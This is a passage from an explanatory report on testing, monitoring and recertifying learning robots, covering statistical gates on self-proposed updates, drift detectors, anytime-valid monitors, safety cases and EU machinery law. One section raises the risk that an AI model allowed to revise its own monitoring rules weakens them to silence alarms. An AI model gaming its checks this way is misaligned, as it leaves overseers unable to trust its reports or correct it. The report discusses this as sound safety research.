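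An error budget can cover this, but it has to cover every path the developer might have taken. Fifteen yes-or-no results allow 32,767 different tests, so dividing the budget equally leaves almost nothing for each. In a second simulation, where most updates were good, equal division approved an average of two updates out of up to fifteen, while the best alternative approved 5.5. That method passed an approved update's share of the budget to later tests, and it needed a smaller correction when the developer's updates stayed close to a procedure written down beforehand.

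Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran a harder version of the experiment. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the researchers tested the changes on the same test set every time. The table gives results from 30 runs with 2,000 test cases.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | Accepted without real gain, all runs | Final true improvement |
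|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Budget divided equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The paper's own method, REUSE, returns only the decision to the program proposing changes. It divides the budget among all possible histories of decisions, giving more to early rounds and to histories with few approvals. As a result, the standard of proof rises steeply. If the total budget is 5% and two versions differ on a tenth of the test cases, then by the paper's formula the smallest improvement that 2,000 cases can reliably detect is 2.7 points in round one and 6.3 points by round 200, after three approvals.

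The result is impressive because REUSE accepted a quarter as many changes as the highest-score rule and reached the same accuracy. About a fifth of the changes accepted under the highest-score rule were useless or harmful. But the experiment measured only classification accuracy, and Sun and colleagues leave safety as a second measure to future work. A robot's maker can't assume that a gate that protects the success rate also keeps people safe.

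Other methods replace the test data from time to time. *TAME* (2026) sets an error bound for a test set that the developer discards after a fixed number of approvals. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) keeps the simple divided budget but requires the developer to freeze each candidate before collecting fresh test data. Any correction can also be too strong. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a moderate correction led to larger final gains than no correction, and stronger corrections led to smaller gains.

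If the maker always runs physical tests of the warehouse arm with the same forty boxes on the same conveyor, the results aren't entirely fresh data, even though each test produces new trials. After a dozen releases, the developers will have learned which boxes cause trouble.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Robot researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials of each learned controller. That is too few to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, which takes about 356 trials of each controller, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), quotes a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

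Adding trials until the result looks clear raises the chance of a wrong conclusion, because an ordinary statistical test is valid only if the data are checked once. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials beforehand, and STEP spreads the permitted error over all the checks.

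| Task | Success rates of the two controllers | Trials of each before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (physical robot) | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate (physical robot) | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56% | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 225 |

Testing reveals large differences between versions quickly, but bio-creep is a gradual decline made up of small ones. The carrot test couldn't establish whether an eight-point difference was real, and the arm's margin is only one point.

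Graded scores help. In 2026 some of the same researchers published N-SCORE, a test that gives partial credit for completing part of a task. As Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Success*, the evidence starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials. At 20, the evaluator can declare the new controller better with at most a 5% risk of a false claim. With a stake of 0.5, eight complete wins in a row are enough.

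On five household tasks with physical robots, a fixed plan called for 500 trials. STEP needed 376 with pass-or-fail scores, and N-SCORE needed 286 with partial credit. For cutting an apple, 50 trials of each controller weren't enough to tell the two apart by success alone, but 29 were enough with partial credit. A maker could adapt the method to test for non-inferiority by adding the allowed margin to the new version's score, though a one-point margin would still take a great many trials.

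The choice of score matters more for safety than for research. An arm that gets further through its task by passing close to a worker would score higher on progress. The maker should also grade behavior that can precede an injury, such as how close the arm passes to a dummy or how soon it slows down.

These tests also need independent trials. *Physical AI* points out that trials can affect one another's results or share the same sources of error when they use the same setup or operator, or when the robot runs continuously. A hundred lifts in one afternoon under the same lighting provide less information than a hundred spread over ten sites.

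A better average can hide a large drop in performance on one task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 blind physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, controller and conditions. Controllers that started from a large multitask model beat single-task ones on average. But in a simulated test of turning a cup upside down, the controller that started from the large model succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. An update to the warehouse arm could likewise improve its average while making it much worse at one approved task, which is a reason to test each task separately and divide the error budget among tasks as well.

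### Harms too rare to show up in tests

Robots drop boxes often enough for the maker to count the drops, but they hit people so rarely that the maker usually has only a run of trials without harm. If each trial carries a probability p of harm, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. After 100 harmless trials, the true rate could still be about 3%.

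To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, that takes three weeks of testing day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A version that harms someone once in every 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure.

Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per box is not very safe for an arm that lifts 1,000 boxes a day, since it allows an average of one harmful event every ten days. The usual limit for safety functions is one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show by testing alone that the arm meets this limit, the maker would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take one arm over 340 years.

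No maker can repeat that for each update, so this part of the safety argument must rely on the scanner and the speed limit. Where safety depends on the learned model's decisions, as when a robot uses a knife in a kitchen, small updates could raise the risk several times over without any test detecting it.

### Simulation, silent trials and staged release

A simulator can run 30,000 lifts without endangering anyone. But the 3/n limit then applies to the simulated arm, and the real one may behave differently. TRI's team found two tasks on which robots did better in reality than in simulation, probably in part because a time limit in the simulation cut off slow attempts.

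In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues correct for such gaps by repeating some physical trials in simulation. If a controller scores 90% over hundreds of simulated trials, but the physical trials score 4 points below their simulated counterparts, the corrected estimate is 86%, with a margin of error that reflects how much the paired results differ. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the method narrowed the range of uncertainty from 18.7 points to 16, and overall it saved 20% to 25% of physical trials.

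When the starting positions changed, the correlation between physical and simulated results for one controller fell from 0.59 to about zero, and the simulations saved nothing. A maker can't assume that a simulator that predicted the last version's behavior well will do the same for the next. A simulation also contains only the hazards somebody put in, so it is better at finding faults than at proving there are none.

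In a silent trial, the new version runs beside the live one. It receives the same camera images and computes its own commands, but these never reach the motors. The maker can count how often the new version commands a speed above 1 m/s, in real light and with real boxes, without putting anyone at risk. Reviewers can save time by checking only the moments when the two versions' commands differ. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this idea into a formal test of whether an update has made a model worse.

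A silent trial can check the new version's single commands but not its whole movements, because the live version decides what happens next. If the new version would have reached to the left of a box and the live one reaches to the right, the next image shows the arm on the right, where the new version would never have taken it. The trial also can't show how people would react to the new version's movements. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a related problem in medicine, where a cancer test's results affect what doctors and patients do, which can make it impossible to measure whether the test was right.

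Staged release lets the new version control real robot arms, starting at a few sites. Of the three methods, only this one tests the robot's complete behaviour among real workers, but it also exposes them to any hazards the earlier tests missed. The results are misleading if the first sites are unusually tidy or if staff there watch the robot closely because they know it has changed.

The amount of evidence depends on what the maker counts. One arm lifts 14,000 boxes in two weeks. If nothing goes wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the rate of harm of about 1 in 4,700 lifts. But if people step into the scanner's zone twenty times a day, that makes only 280 encounters, and the limit is just over 1% per encounter. The maker can get much better evidence by sending a dummy into the zone thousands of times before the first release.

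## How is a robot watched for change while it works?

A robot that passed every test before release can still meet conditions that no test covered. Its maker therefore has to keep collecting evidence while the robot works, about its inputs, its behaviour and the physical assumptions behind its safeguards. Each of these can change without the others. For example, worn brakes lengthen the arm's stopping distance without changing the camera images.

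The table sets out checks for the warehouse arm, with invented thresholds.

| What to watch | Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of boxes whose images differ from those in the tests | 3% in a day, against 1% in the tests | Set unfamiliar boxes aside for a person and save their images for retraining |
| Behaviour: filter | Safety filter corrections per 1,000 lifts | Twice the rate in the tests | Go back to the last approved version |
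| Behaviour: near misses | Distance between the arm and a person after each protective stop | Under 30 cm | Cut the top speed to 0.5 m/s until an engineer has reviewed the recording |
| Assumption: braking | Deceleration in each stop | Under 4.2 m/s² | Cut the top speed to 0.8 m/s and service the brakes |
| Assumption: load | Weight measured at the wrist | Over 10 kg | Put the load back down |
| Assumption: sensor error | Scanner's reading of a fixed post at a known distance | Wrong by over 2 cm | Stop until a technician has realigned the scanner |

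The alarm threshold for braking is higher than the 4 m/s² that the filter assumes. If a new arm brakes at 4.5 m/s², an alarm at 4.2 m/s² gives the maker time to act before braking falls below 4 m/s² and the filter's calculation becomes wrong.

The maker can't tell from a rise in filter corrections alone what caused it. The model or the boxes may have changed, or the manager may have moved a packing table so that people stand closer. A fall can also indicate a problem, because the filter will intervene less often if its camera has slipped and no longer covers the walkway. The maker should therefore set a lower threshold as well as an upper one.

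### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

A common way to detect unfamiliar images uses the robot's own neural network. As the network turns an image into a movement, it computes a long list of numbers called features, which are similar for similar scenes. The maker stores the features of the test images, and the robot measures how far the features of each new image are from the closest stored ones. It flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. If the maker sets the threshold so that 99% of familiar images fall below it, the robot will flag about 10 of every 1,000 familiar images. A higher threshold would flag fewer familiar images but miss more unfamiliar ones.

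The detector can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. A new logo on the cardboard might trigger it without affecting the grip. Heavier goods in identical boxes wouldn't trigger it, but the arm would drop more of them, so the maker also has to count drops.

The robot needs a safe response to a flagged image. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that engineers write a contract stating each component's assumptions, including the quality of its sensor data, the longest acceptable delay and the conditions it was built for. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on its best guess. A people detector would also send the rest of the robot its uncertainty and evidence along with the label "person". The paper is a research agenda and reports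 no experiments, but the idea suits a safeguard well because the arm can slow down for an "unknown" as it would for a person.

A rising share of flagged boxes, rather than a single odd one, suggests drift. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) uses one of the simplest drift detectors. The detector compares the success rate in the latest batch of results with that in the previous batch, and raises an alarm if the rate has fallen by more than a fixed margin.

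A larger margin causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The arm normally drops about 20 of its 1,000 boxes a day, and chance moves that number by four or five. If the maker compares each day with the day before and sets the margin at 13 extra drops, chance will cause about eight false alarms a year. A margin of 20 reduces this to about one every three years. Either margin would very probably catch an overnight switch to glossy boxes that raised daily drops from 20 to 56.

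A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the drop rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the five extra drops a day are hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. The weekly total would rise from 140 to 175, an increase of about twice the normal variation between weeks, so the maker would need at least a week of data, and even then the increase could be due to chance.

A detector that compares only neighbouring batches can miss gradual drift. Suppose the supplier phases in the glossy boxes over two months. The number of drops per day rises by less than one each day, so no day looks much worse than the last. This is the same problem as bio-creep in updates, and it has the same remedy. The maker should also compare current results with those from the approved tests.

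### Why repeated checks need a different test

As in trials of a new controller, repeated checks make an ordinary statistical test less reliable. A monitor that applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each day's results will raise about 18 false alarms a year on a robot that hasn't changed. Testing the running total after each new result doesn't solve this, because the total fluctuates and may cross the alarm threshold by chance.

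Lanotte measured the effect in a simulation. A candidate rule needed a success rate of 90%, and the test could approve it after any of up to 6,000 results. An ordinary test applied repeatedly wrongly approved the rule in 190 of 1,000 runs when the true rate was 89.9%, and in 56 when it was 89%. Repeated testing increases false alarms in the same way. Two tests that spread their permitted error over all the checks made no wrong approvals at either success rate.

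Testing takes longer with the correction. For a rule with a true success rate of 98%, the ordinary test typically needed 54 results, an exact test with an error budget needed 240, and the most general test needed 1,461. The exact test assumes that results are independent and that the success rate stays constant. The second assumption is a poor one for a monitor, which is meant to detect change.

Tests that remain valid however often somebody looks are called anytime-valid. Many of them multiply up evidence from a starting value of 1, as N-SCORE does when it compares two controllers. A monitor uses its evidence, M, to bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the bets can't make money on average, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits how often M can ever grow large:

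Pr(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring is at most 5%, even if the robot checks M twenty times a second.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply this kind of bet to the mathematics behind a robot's safety. A barrier certificate is a function B that works as a danger score for the robot's state x. (It runs in the opposite direction to the margin h in a control barrier function, which shrinks as danger grows.) B is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average it must not rise:

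E[B(next state) | current state x] ≤ B(x)

If these conditions hold, a robot that starts with a score of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region. The condition on the average is the most likely to fail. When a neural network learns B from sample runs, the condition may not hold in states the samples missed. Worn joints or an unexpected push can also make it fail later.

After each step, the monitor calculates the change in the score, δ, and multiplies its evidence by

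1 + λδ

where λ is the stake. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the stake is 5, the evidence grows by 10%. If B then falls back, the evidence shrinks by 10%. A brief wobble therefore leaves little trace, while a steady rise compounds. The monitor sets λ from earlier changes only, by dividing the sum of recent changes by the sum of their squares. If recent changes add up to a fall, it bets nothing and keeps the evidence it has.

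Cao and colleagues first tried the monitor on simple simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. When the certificate was valid and α was 5%, the monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. When the certificate was invalid, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of starting states, compared with only 18–24% for a simpler monitor that bet on B in a fixed way.

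The next experiment used the vision-language-action model π0.5 to control a simulated robot arm in three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. It introduced six faults, such as turning every movement command by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force of 25 newtons. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. In 180 faulty runs without the monitor, the arm left the workspace 83 times. With the monitor, whose alarm locked the joint brakes, it left 19 times.

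The result depended heavily on the monitor's patience, meaning how strong the evidence of a change must be early in a run before it raises an alarm. A patient monitor requires much stronger evidence, in case the disturbance is temporary, while an impatient one requires less but has a looser limit on false alarms.

| Evidence needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
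|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient: from 3.7 at the start to 10 at the end | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant: 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Patient: from 546 at the start to 10 at the end | 10% | 63 | 65 |

None of the three settings caused a false alarm in 30 runs without a fault, though with so few runs the true rate could still be almost 10%. The stops prevented few successes, because most faults had already ruined the task. The arm completed 12 faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with the monitor on its impatient setting.

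Stopping the arm also provided data for a repair. Cao and colleagues used three further runs to estimate how each fault distorted the arm's commands, then corrected for it. With this correction, the arm completed 101 of the 180 runs and left the workspace once. Rotated commands are an easy fault to correct this way. A manufacturer would also have to treat the correction as an update and test it before release.

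The monitor needs time to build up evidence. When it did give warning, the alarm typically came 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left the workspace. Some faults drove the arm out in under two seconds, before the evidence was strong enough. This kind of monitoring therefore can't replace a safety filter that checks every command. It is better suited to detecting when the filter's assumptions have failed.

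An alarm also doesn't mean an accident is close. In one simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none left the safe region, because the certificate had become invalid without the system becoming unsafe. The maker still has to investigate, but operators who get many such alarms may start to ignore them.

The method will be harder to use in a warehouse. The simulator gave the monitor 134 exact measurements, including the position of every object, which a real arm would have to estimate from its sensors. The false-alarm limit also applies to each run separately. If each of the arm's 1,000 daily lifts is a run, a 10% limit permits an average of 100 false stops a day. To keep the chance of any false stop in a day below 10%, the maker could divide the 10% among the lifts, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 10,000. Evidence that grows at a steady percentage rate would take four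 times as long to reach the higher threshold.

### Safety cases that follow the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the warehouse arm, the claim that it stops before reaching a person depends on smaller claims, including that the brakes decelerate it by at least 4 m/s² and that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. Engineers traditionally write the argument before release, so if the brakes wear out two years later, the document still contains the old braking claim.

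An updated safety case links each claim to the monitor that could show it to be false. If a brake alarm went off, engineers would review the claim about braking and every claim that depends on it, such as those about the size of the scanner's zone and the speeds the filter allows. They wouldn't have to review the rest of the argument, such as the claims about the gripper.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) built part of such a system for an imagined inspection robot in a nuclear store. The robot drives between four points and measures radiation. A separate safety controller slows it down when radiation passes one limit and halts it at a higher one. In both states it ignores commands from the operator and the navigation software.

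Two kinds of software checked the design. One examined every sequence of events in a model of the controller to confirm, for example, that the controller could never get stuck. The other, PRISM, calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot would enter a forbidden zone.

| Step | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Rerunning PRISM after an engineer saves changed requirements | Automatic |
| Rewriting the matching part of the safety argument with the new results | Automatic |
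| Linking the results of the other checking program to the argument | By hand |
| Marking which claims need monitoring and how costly their evidence is to renew | By hand |
| Reopening claims when a monitor raises an alarm | Proposed, not built |
| Working out which claims an update affects | Proposed, not built |

The automation prevents the mistakes people make when they copy results into a long document. But it starts when an engineer edits a file, not when the robot reports something new. PRISM's results also depend on the numbers in its model, such as the chance of straying into a forbidden zone on each move. If floor damage doubles that chance and nobody changes the model, the software will keep producing an argument with the wrong probability in it.

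The robot in the example had no learned components, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave those to future work. They would automate updates to low-impact claims and keep people in charge of high-stakes ones. That division seems right for the warehouse arm. Software can recalculate the scanner's zone from new braking data, but an engineer should decide whether worn brakes also cast doubt on other claims.

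### When the monitored rules themselves change

Sometimes a monitoring rule becomes outdated even though the robot is working properly. Suppose a monitor checks that the arm slows down within 0.3 seconds whenever something enters its outer zone. If the warehouse then brings in automatic trolleys that pass through all day, the rule causes constant alarms. An AI model could study the records and propose a better rule, but a model allowed to rewrite its own rules could also stop the alarms by weakening them.

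Lanotte therefore treats the model that proposes rules as untrusted and uses a separate program to decide whether to accept them. The designer specifies which parts of a rule can't be revised and sets a permitted range for its time limits and thresholds. If a proposed rule stays within these bounds, the program tests it on new data while the old rule remains in force. The new rule takes over only if the data show that the robot meets it often enough. The program divides an error budget among all the revisions it will ever accept. It judges each event by the rule in force when the event began, so a revision can't turn an earlier failure into a success.

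Checking the overall success rate is not enough. Suppose trolleys account for 95% of the objects entering the arm's zone and people, the protected case, for 5%. If the arm slowed correctly for every trolley but never for a person, it would succeed 95% of the time and pass a test that required 90%. Lanotte simulated this pattern and found that a test of the overall rate accepted the behaviour in all 200 runs, while a test that also required 90% success in the protected cases accepted it in none.

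A simulated hospital monitor showed a less extreme version. The proposed rule gave staff more time to respond to low-oxygen alarms. Staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms, but to only 60.8% of the critical ones. The overall test accepted the rule after 3,321 alarms, and the stricter test never did. The model that proposed the rule had no data on the success rate for critical alarms, so it optimised the rate it could measure.

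The stricter test needs a lot of data on rare cases. Even with no failures, Lanotte's method needs 928 protected cases to show a 90% success rate. If only 1% of events are protected, the monitor has to observe about 92,800 events. If people enter the arm's zone twenty times a day, 928 encounters would take more than six weeks. The test can also hold back good rules. A rule with a true success rate of 92% in protected cases didn't pass in any of 100 long runs.

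The guarantee covers only the data used. Lanotte points out that different futures can follow the same records, so no test on past events can prove that the new rule will work in the future. A maker could reasonably let software revise the rule for trolleys this way, but an engineer should still make any changes to the rule for people, because 90% is far from good enough.

### What regulators require

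Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor it after sale, in proportion to its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to judge whether it still complies with the law. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The article sets no thresholds, so a provider has to choose and defend its own.

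Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the 2026 amendments on monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 27 July, with a grace period. The amendments let the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where other product laws already give equal protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it doesn't include Article 72.

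Article 72 no longer applies directly to machinery, and equivalent duties may not take effect until August 2028. Until then, a maker can comply with the Machinery Regulation's logging duties without studying the logs for trends. A list of planned guidelines on IPEX, a site where European parliaments share documents, includes one set on monitoring high-risk AI after sale and another on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact.

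In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a failure that could happen in the meantime, in which a forklift's AI braking system doesn't recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the AI Act standards available to makers during the transition can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The existing logging duties might supply part of the missing record if the braking system counts as self-evolving, but whether it does is disputed.

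The FDA is still gathering ideas on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. It asked for public comments on 30 September 2025, after an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, according to its announcement. Newberger (2025) reports in *Request for Comments* that the agency wanted practical ways to manage performance drift, "such as detecting changes in input and output". *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) lists the other topics, including what should trigger a response and what the response should be. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

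The request created no new duties. Its focus on inputs and outputs suits software that reads scans, but a rule for robots would also have to cover brakes, loads and sensors. It would also need to specify who acts on an alarm, since the maker may receive the data but only the warehouse manager can clear the floor. Whether an alarm also obliges the maker to have the robot reassessed is a separate legal question.

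### Harms that monitoring misses

Monitoring works best for frequent events. Suppose an update raises a robot arm's chance of injuring someone from 1 in 10 million lifts to 1 in 1 million. At 1,000 lifts a day, the arm would still have a 69% chance of working for a year without an injury. A fleet of 500 arms would provide evidence of the change much sooner, but only because someone would be injured about every two days instead of every 20.

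Near misses give earlier warning than injuries do, if both have the same causes. An arm that often stops 25 centimetres from people will probably hit someone eventually, and its maker can count those stops. But the link between near misses and injuries can change. If the arm starts carrying tins instead of boxes, it may come close to people no more often than before but do more damage each time it hits someone.

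A monitor can also share the weakness it is supposed to detect. If the forklift's camera doesn't recognise a person, the system won't brake or record a near miss. The arm's scanner likewise misses a hand that reaches in above its beam. A maker can reduce this problem by checking the records against an independent sensor or by asking workers to report close calls that the robot didn't log.

Some harms have no measurable warning sign. A kitchen robot might hand over a thousand spoons correctly and then give a child a paring knife without crossing any threshold in the table. The maker has to prevent such harms in advance through the limits on the robot's tasks.

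## When must a changed robot be certified again?

A monitoring alarm doesn't by itself oblige anyone to certify a robot again. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot already in use needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. The European Union defines this term in Article 3(16), and a change has to meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine's sale or first use, by physical or digital means.
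- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The added danger requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The warehouse arm's safety control system includes the circuit that stops the arm when its scanner detects a person. A plain fence bolted to the floor doesn't connect to that circuit, so a change that needs only a plain fence is not substantial, however dangerous the arm would be without the fence. The article's wording is binding, and it is narrower than the preamble's, which refers to "new significant protective measures". Repairs and maintenance also don't count as substantial changes if the machine still complies afterwards.

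Murphy (2026), a lawyer at the automation company Pilz, writes in *Machine head* that under the old directive, machine makers, integrators and national bodies had to judge for themselves which changes were substantial. Murphy considers the new definition clearer. It is clearer for a factory that upgrades an old press, but it works less well for a robot whose behaviour changes while its hardware stays the same.

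### Three changes to the warehouse arm

| Change | Did the maker plan it? | Does it add danger? | Does it need the listed protective measures? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker installs a retrained grasping model that keeps to the old limits | Usually | No | No | No |
| A customer teaches the arm to swing at 1.5 m/s | No | Yes | Depends on the remedy | Depends on the remedy |
| A customer fits a powered cutter to open boxes | No | Yes | Yes, a guard that stops the blade when someone opens it | Yes |

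The retrained model does not meet several conditions of the test for a substantial change. Even if the maker had never planned to retrain the model, the arm would still lift the same boxes at the same speed inside the same zone. If the new model drops 3% of boxes instead of 2%, the risk to people's feet goes up, but the change is still not substantial because the remedy is safety shoes or a better model, not a guard or a stronger base.

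Whether the faster swing requires a new assessment depends on how the customer makes it safe. The swing makes the scanner's zone 40 centimetres too short, so the risk has clearly increased. If the customer wires a light curtain into the stop circuit, the change is substantial, because the curtain is a new protective device that modifies the safety control system. A plain fence doesn't modify that system, so the change isn't substantial. Enlarging the zone in the existing scanner's settings changes the safety controls but adds no device, so on the literal wording this isn't substantial either.

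A fence is good protection, so that route does little harm. The enlarged zone is more worrying because the customer may get the calculation wrong, and Article 3(16) does not require them to have it checked.

The original maker may also be at fault. Annex III forbids changes to settings by operators if those changes could lead to a hazardous situation. If nothing stops a customer from teaching the arm to exceed 1 m/s, the arm probably violated that rule when it was sold. If the maker locked the speed, the customer can still teach the arm shorter pauses or a different stacking pattern without a new assessment, because the maker planned for that kind of teaching.

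The cutter is the easiest case because a moving blade is a new hazard, and a guard that stops it has to be wired into the safety controls. If the cutter is so heavy that the arm needs stronger floor bolts, the change also meets the alternative condition about stability and strength. However, adding the same cutter would not be a substantial modification if the maker had offered it as an option and covered it in the original risk assessment.

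The cutter's supplier may have duties too. A device that an operator attaches to a machine to give it a new function is "interchangeable equipment" and needs its own conformity assessment. The definition excludes tools, so a replacement blade wouldn't need an assessment, but a powered head that turns a stacking arm into a box opener probably would.

### Learning that never triggers the test

Some changes could make a robot much more dangerous without ever counting as substantial modifications.

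A maker that designed the arm to learn from practice can argue that it planned whatever the arm learned. Like the AI Act, the Regulation doesn't specify how precise such a plan must be, so a maker might rely on a very vague one.

Article 3(16) measures a change by the hardware needed to make it safe. That suits presses and saws, but the most serious changes in learned behaviour may need no hardware at all. Suppose an update that nobody planned in detail leaves a kitchen robot passing knives blade first. No fence, scanner or stronger base would fix that. The robot would need more training or a ban on handling knives.

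A change in the robot's surroundings doesn't meet the test for recertification either, because nobody has modified the machine. This was the case when the warehouse manager moved the packing table closer to the arm.

The maker's other duties are a good reply to much of this. Its original risk assessment has to cover hazards from intended learning, and the control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its task and movement space. Planned learning needs no new assessment because the first one should have covered it. On this view, a maker can't claim to have foreseen a change whose risks it never assessed. If the arm learns something hazardous anyway, its design did not meet Annex III, and the authorities can act without proving a substantial modification. A maker with reason to believe that its machine doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform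 the authorities if the machine presents a risk.

The gap is narrower still when the maker also sells new arms with the retrained model. Article 3(16) concerns machines already sold, but each new arm is a new product, and the maker's declaration has to be true of it. The maker therefore has to check the model against Annex III anyway.

The reply is convincing about the maker's duties but weaker on who would discover a bad update. No outsider has to check the self-assessed arm after it goes on sale, so an authority may learn of a bad update only through an accident or a complaint. The reply also doesn't help much when customers make the changes. If a customer's change adds risk but doesn't meet the test, the customer takes on none of the maker's duties, and the maker may not know about the change. National rules on the use of machines at work may fill this gap, since the Regulation lets member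 states set them.

### When a customer becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. The warehouse company that fits the cutter therefore takes on the manufacturer's duties for the arm, including the risk assessment, technical documentation and declaration of conformity.

For an autonomous machine whose safety relies on sensor data, the documentation should describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how its makers developed, tested and validated it. A customer that stacks boxes would struggle to produce this because it doesn't have that information about the learned controller, so it would need the original maker's help. A sensible customer would ask for that help before buying the cutter, and many would find it cheaper to pay the maker to do the work.

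Murphy suggests that modifiers are responsible only for their modification and its effects on the rest of the machine. Article 18 does not limit their duties this way within a single machine. When several machines work together as an assembly, it limits the duties to the affected machine, so a customer who changes the arm need not reassess the conveyor. Under the preamble, modifiers need not repeat tests on unaffected machines in an assembly. Murphy also warns that after several upgrades by different companies, it can be hard to work out who is responsible for what.

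The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in a way that "might" affect compliance, even if the change isn't substantial. A dealer who retrains the arm's model for a customer's boxes could therefore become the arm's manufacturer, even though a customer who did the same retraining would not.

Private users are exempt, so someone who substantially modifies a household robot for personal use does not become its manufacturer. This is reasonable for a person who attaches a bracket to a lawnmower, but a household robot may accept new tasks from anyone who talks to it. Its maker has to assume that nobody will reassess the robot after the owner teaches it to chop vegetables.

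Article 18 is hardest to apply when the arm changes itself, because the duties fall on the "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a robot is neither. The maker chose the learning method, so it is the obvious candidate for those duties. But if the maker planned the learning, the change falls outside the definition, and nobody has to carry out a new assessment.

### Updates to a certified safety component

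Stricter rules apply when a notified body has examined the product. For example, a supplier that sells a camera with a learned people detector needs a type-examination certificate for it. The supplier must tell the notified body about every modification to the approved type that may affect its compliance or the certificate's validity. Each such modification needs additional approval, issued as an addition to the certificate.

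This rule has no exception for planned changes and applies whether or not a change needs a new guard. Retraining the detector could easily affect how well it recognises people, so a supplier that releases a new model every quarter might need about twenty additions to a five-year certificate. That is slow, but it closes most of the gap in Article 3(16) for the detector, which is the most important component.

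The certificate also expires after at most five years, even if the product has not changed. The supplier has to apply for renewal between twelve and six months before it expires. If nothing relevant has changed in the product, the standards or the state of the art, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery has agreed that the five years run from the date of issue, even for certificates issued before 20 January 2027, when suppliers can first use them. A certificate issued on 1 September 2026 therefore loses almost five months of use.

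Renewal protects future buyers more than current owners. If a review finds that the certificate is no longer valid, the supplier must stop placing the detector on the market. The certificate rules don't require anyone to retest detectors already in use, although the general duty to correct unsafe products still applies. They also don't suit a detector that learns in service, because the notified body approves a type, meaning the design all the detectors share, and each detector would change from that design in its own way.

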